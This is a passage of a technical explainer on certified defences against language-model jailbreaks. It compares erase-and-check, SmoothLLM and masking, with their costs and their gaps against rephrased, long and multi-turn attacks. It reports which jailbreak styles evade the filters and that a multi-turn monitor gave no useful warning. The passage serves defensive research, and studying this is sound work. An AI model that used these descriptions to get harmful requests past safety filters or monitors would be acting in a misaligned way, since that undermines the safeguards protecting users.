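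Erase-and-check avoids this because it rejects a prompt if any one version is flagged, but this also means that a single false alarm rejects a harmless prompt. In the 2023 tests, where the safe prompts were short questions written by ChatGPT, it accepted at least 97% of them when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 comparison on ordinary instructions, it reduced Qwen2.5's score from 61.6% to 34.4%, almost as much as SmoothLLM did.

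The number of versions also depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens:

- At the end, there are d + 1 versions, including the full prompt.
- For one block placed anywhere, the number grows in proportion to d times the length of the prompt. DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens.
- For tokens scattered through the prompt, the program has to try every subset. A prompt of 36 tokens has 2.4 million versions with up to six removed. Even on the short safe prompts in the tests, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

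Checking a random selection of the versions is faster but provides no certificate. Kumar and colleagues still detected over 90% of GCG attacks of up to 20 tokens when they checked 30% of the versions, though a selection of that size includes the original request only about 30% of the time.

Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If the attacker also replaces one word of the request, none of the shortened versions matches the original, so the guarantee no longer applies. Masking covers replaced tokens but not added ones.

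### Rephrasing, long additions and conversations

A fluent jailbreak may share hardly any text with the blunt request behind it. An attacker might present the request as part of a story, or as a question from someone with a good reason to ask. People can see that the request is the same, but the edit distance between the two prompts may be in the hundreds, far beyond any certified radius.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences on 100 such prompts from public sources, using six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%. The average compliance rate across all six models was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check.

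Erase-and-check gave the same result whether it removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which averaged about 400 tokens. One would expect this if no shortened version contains a plain harmful request for the filter to recognise. The results don't refute either guarantee, because the prompts don't meet the conditions. They have no fragile suffix for SmoothLLM to break and no added block for erase-and-check to remove.

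Pratap and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising its compliance from 24% to 38%. They suggest that the noise disturbs the wording that triggers refusals. The evidence for the increase is thin, because it is only just significant at the usual 5% level and they didn't adjust for making 30 such comparisons. Their erase-and-check results give another reason to be cautious about small differences. DeepSeek-R1's compliance rose from 0% to 11% with the filter in place, but a filter can only block prompts, so variation between runs or errors by the judge must have caused that increase.

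These certificates protect a single prompt, but an attacker can also spread a request over several turns, each harmless by itself. Treating the whole conversation as one long input doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker writes about half of it.

Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations in which a monitor scored the text after each turn and could raise an alarm. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of the conversations. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms gave no useful warning. Its stopping rule is mathematically guaranteed to give the fastest possible detection only if the scores tend to rise once an attack begins, and in these conversations they apparently did not.

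### The number of votes a system can afford

SmoothLLM typically uses 20 copies or fewer, while the image certificates used 10,000 to 100,000. At 99.9% confidence, nine unanimous votes cannot even establish that the true share is above one half, and ten barely can. Small certificates for text do not take many more, provided that the votes agree. With 90% of a long prompt masked, the numbers of unanimous votes are:

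| Changed tokens covered | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 217 |

Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds for ten copies of a prompt and 0.7 seconds for one. At that speed, 27 copies would take about 20 seconds, 217 nearly three minutes and 100,000 about 21 hours. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Cheng and colleagues list a response time of 1.95 seconds, which almost certainly doesn't include the 100,000 votes used for their certificates. A deployed system that used fewer votes would need its radii recalculated.

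A small classifier that only labels prompts is much faster than a language model that writes full replies, so it is practical for a safety filter to use a few hundred votes per prompt. Masking is a more serious obstacle, because hiding 90% of the tokens leaves only one or two visible in a typical AdvBench request. A filter that flagged prompts on so little evidence would also reject many harmless ones.
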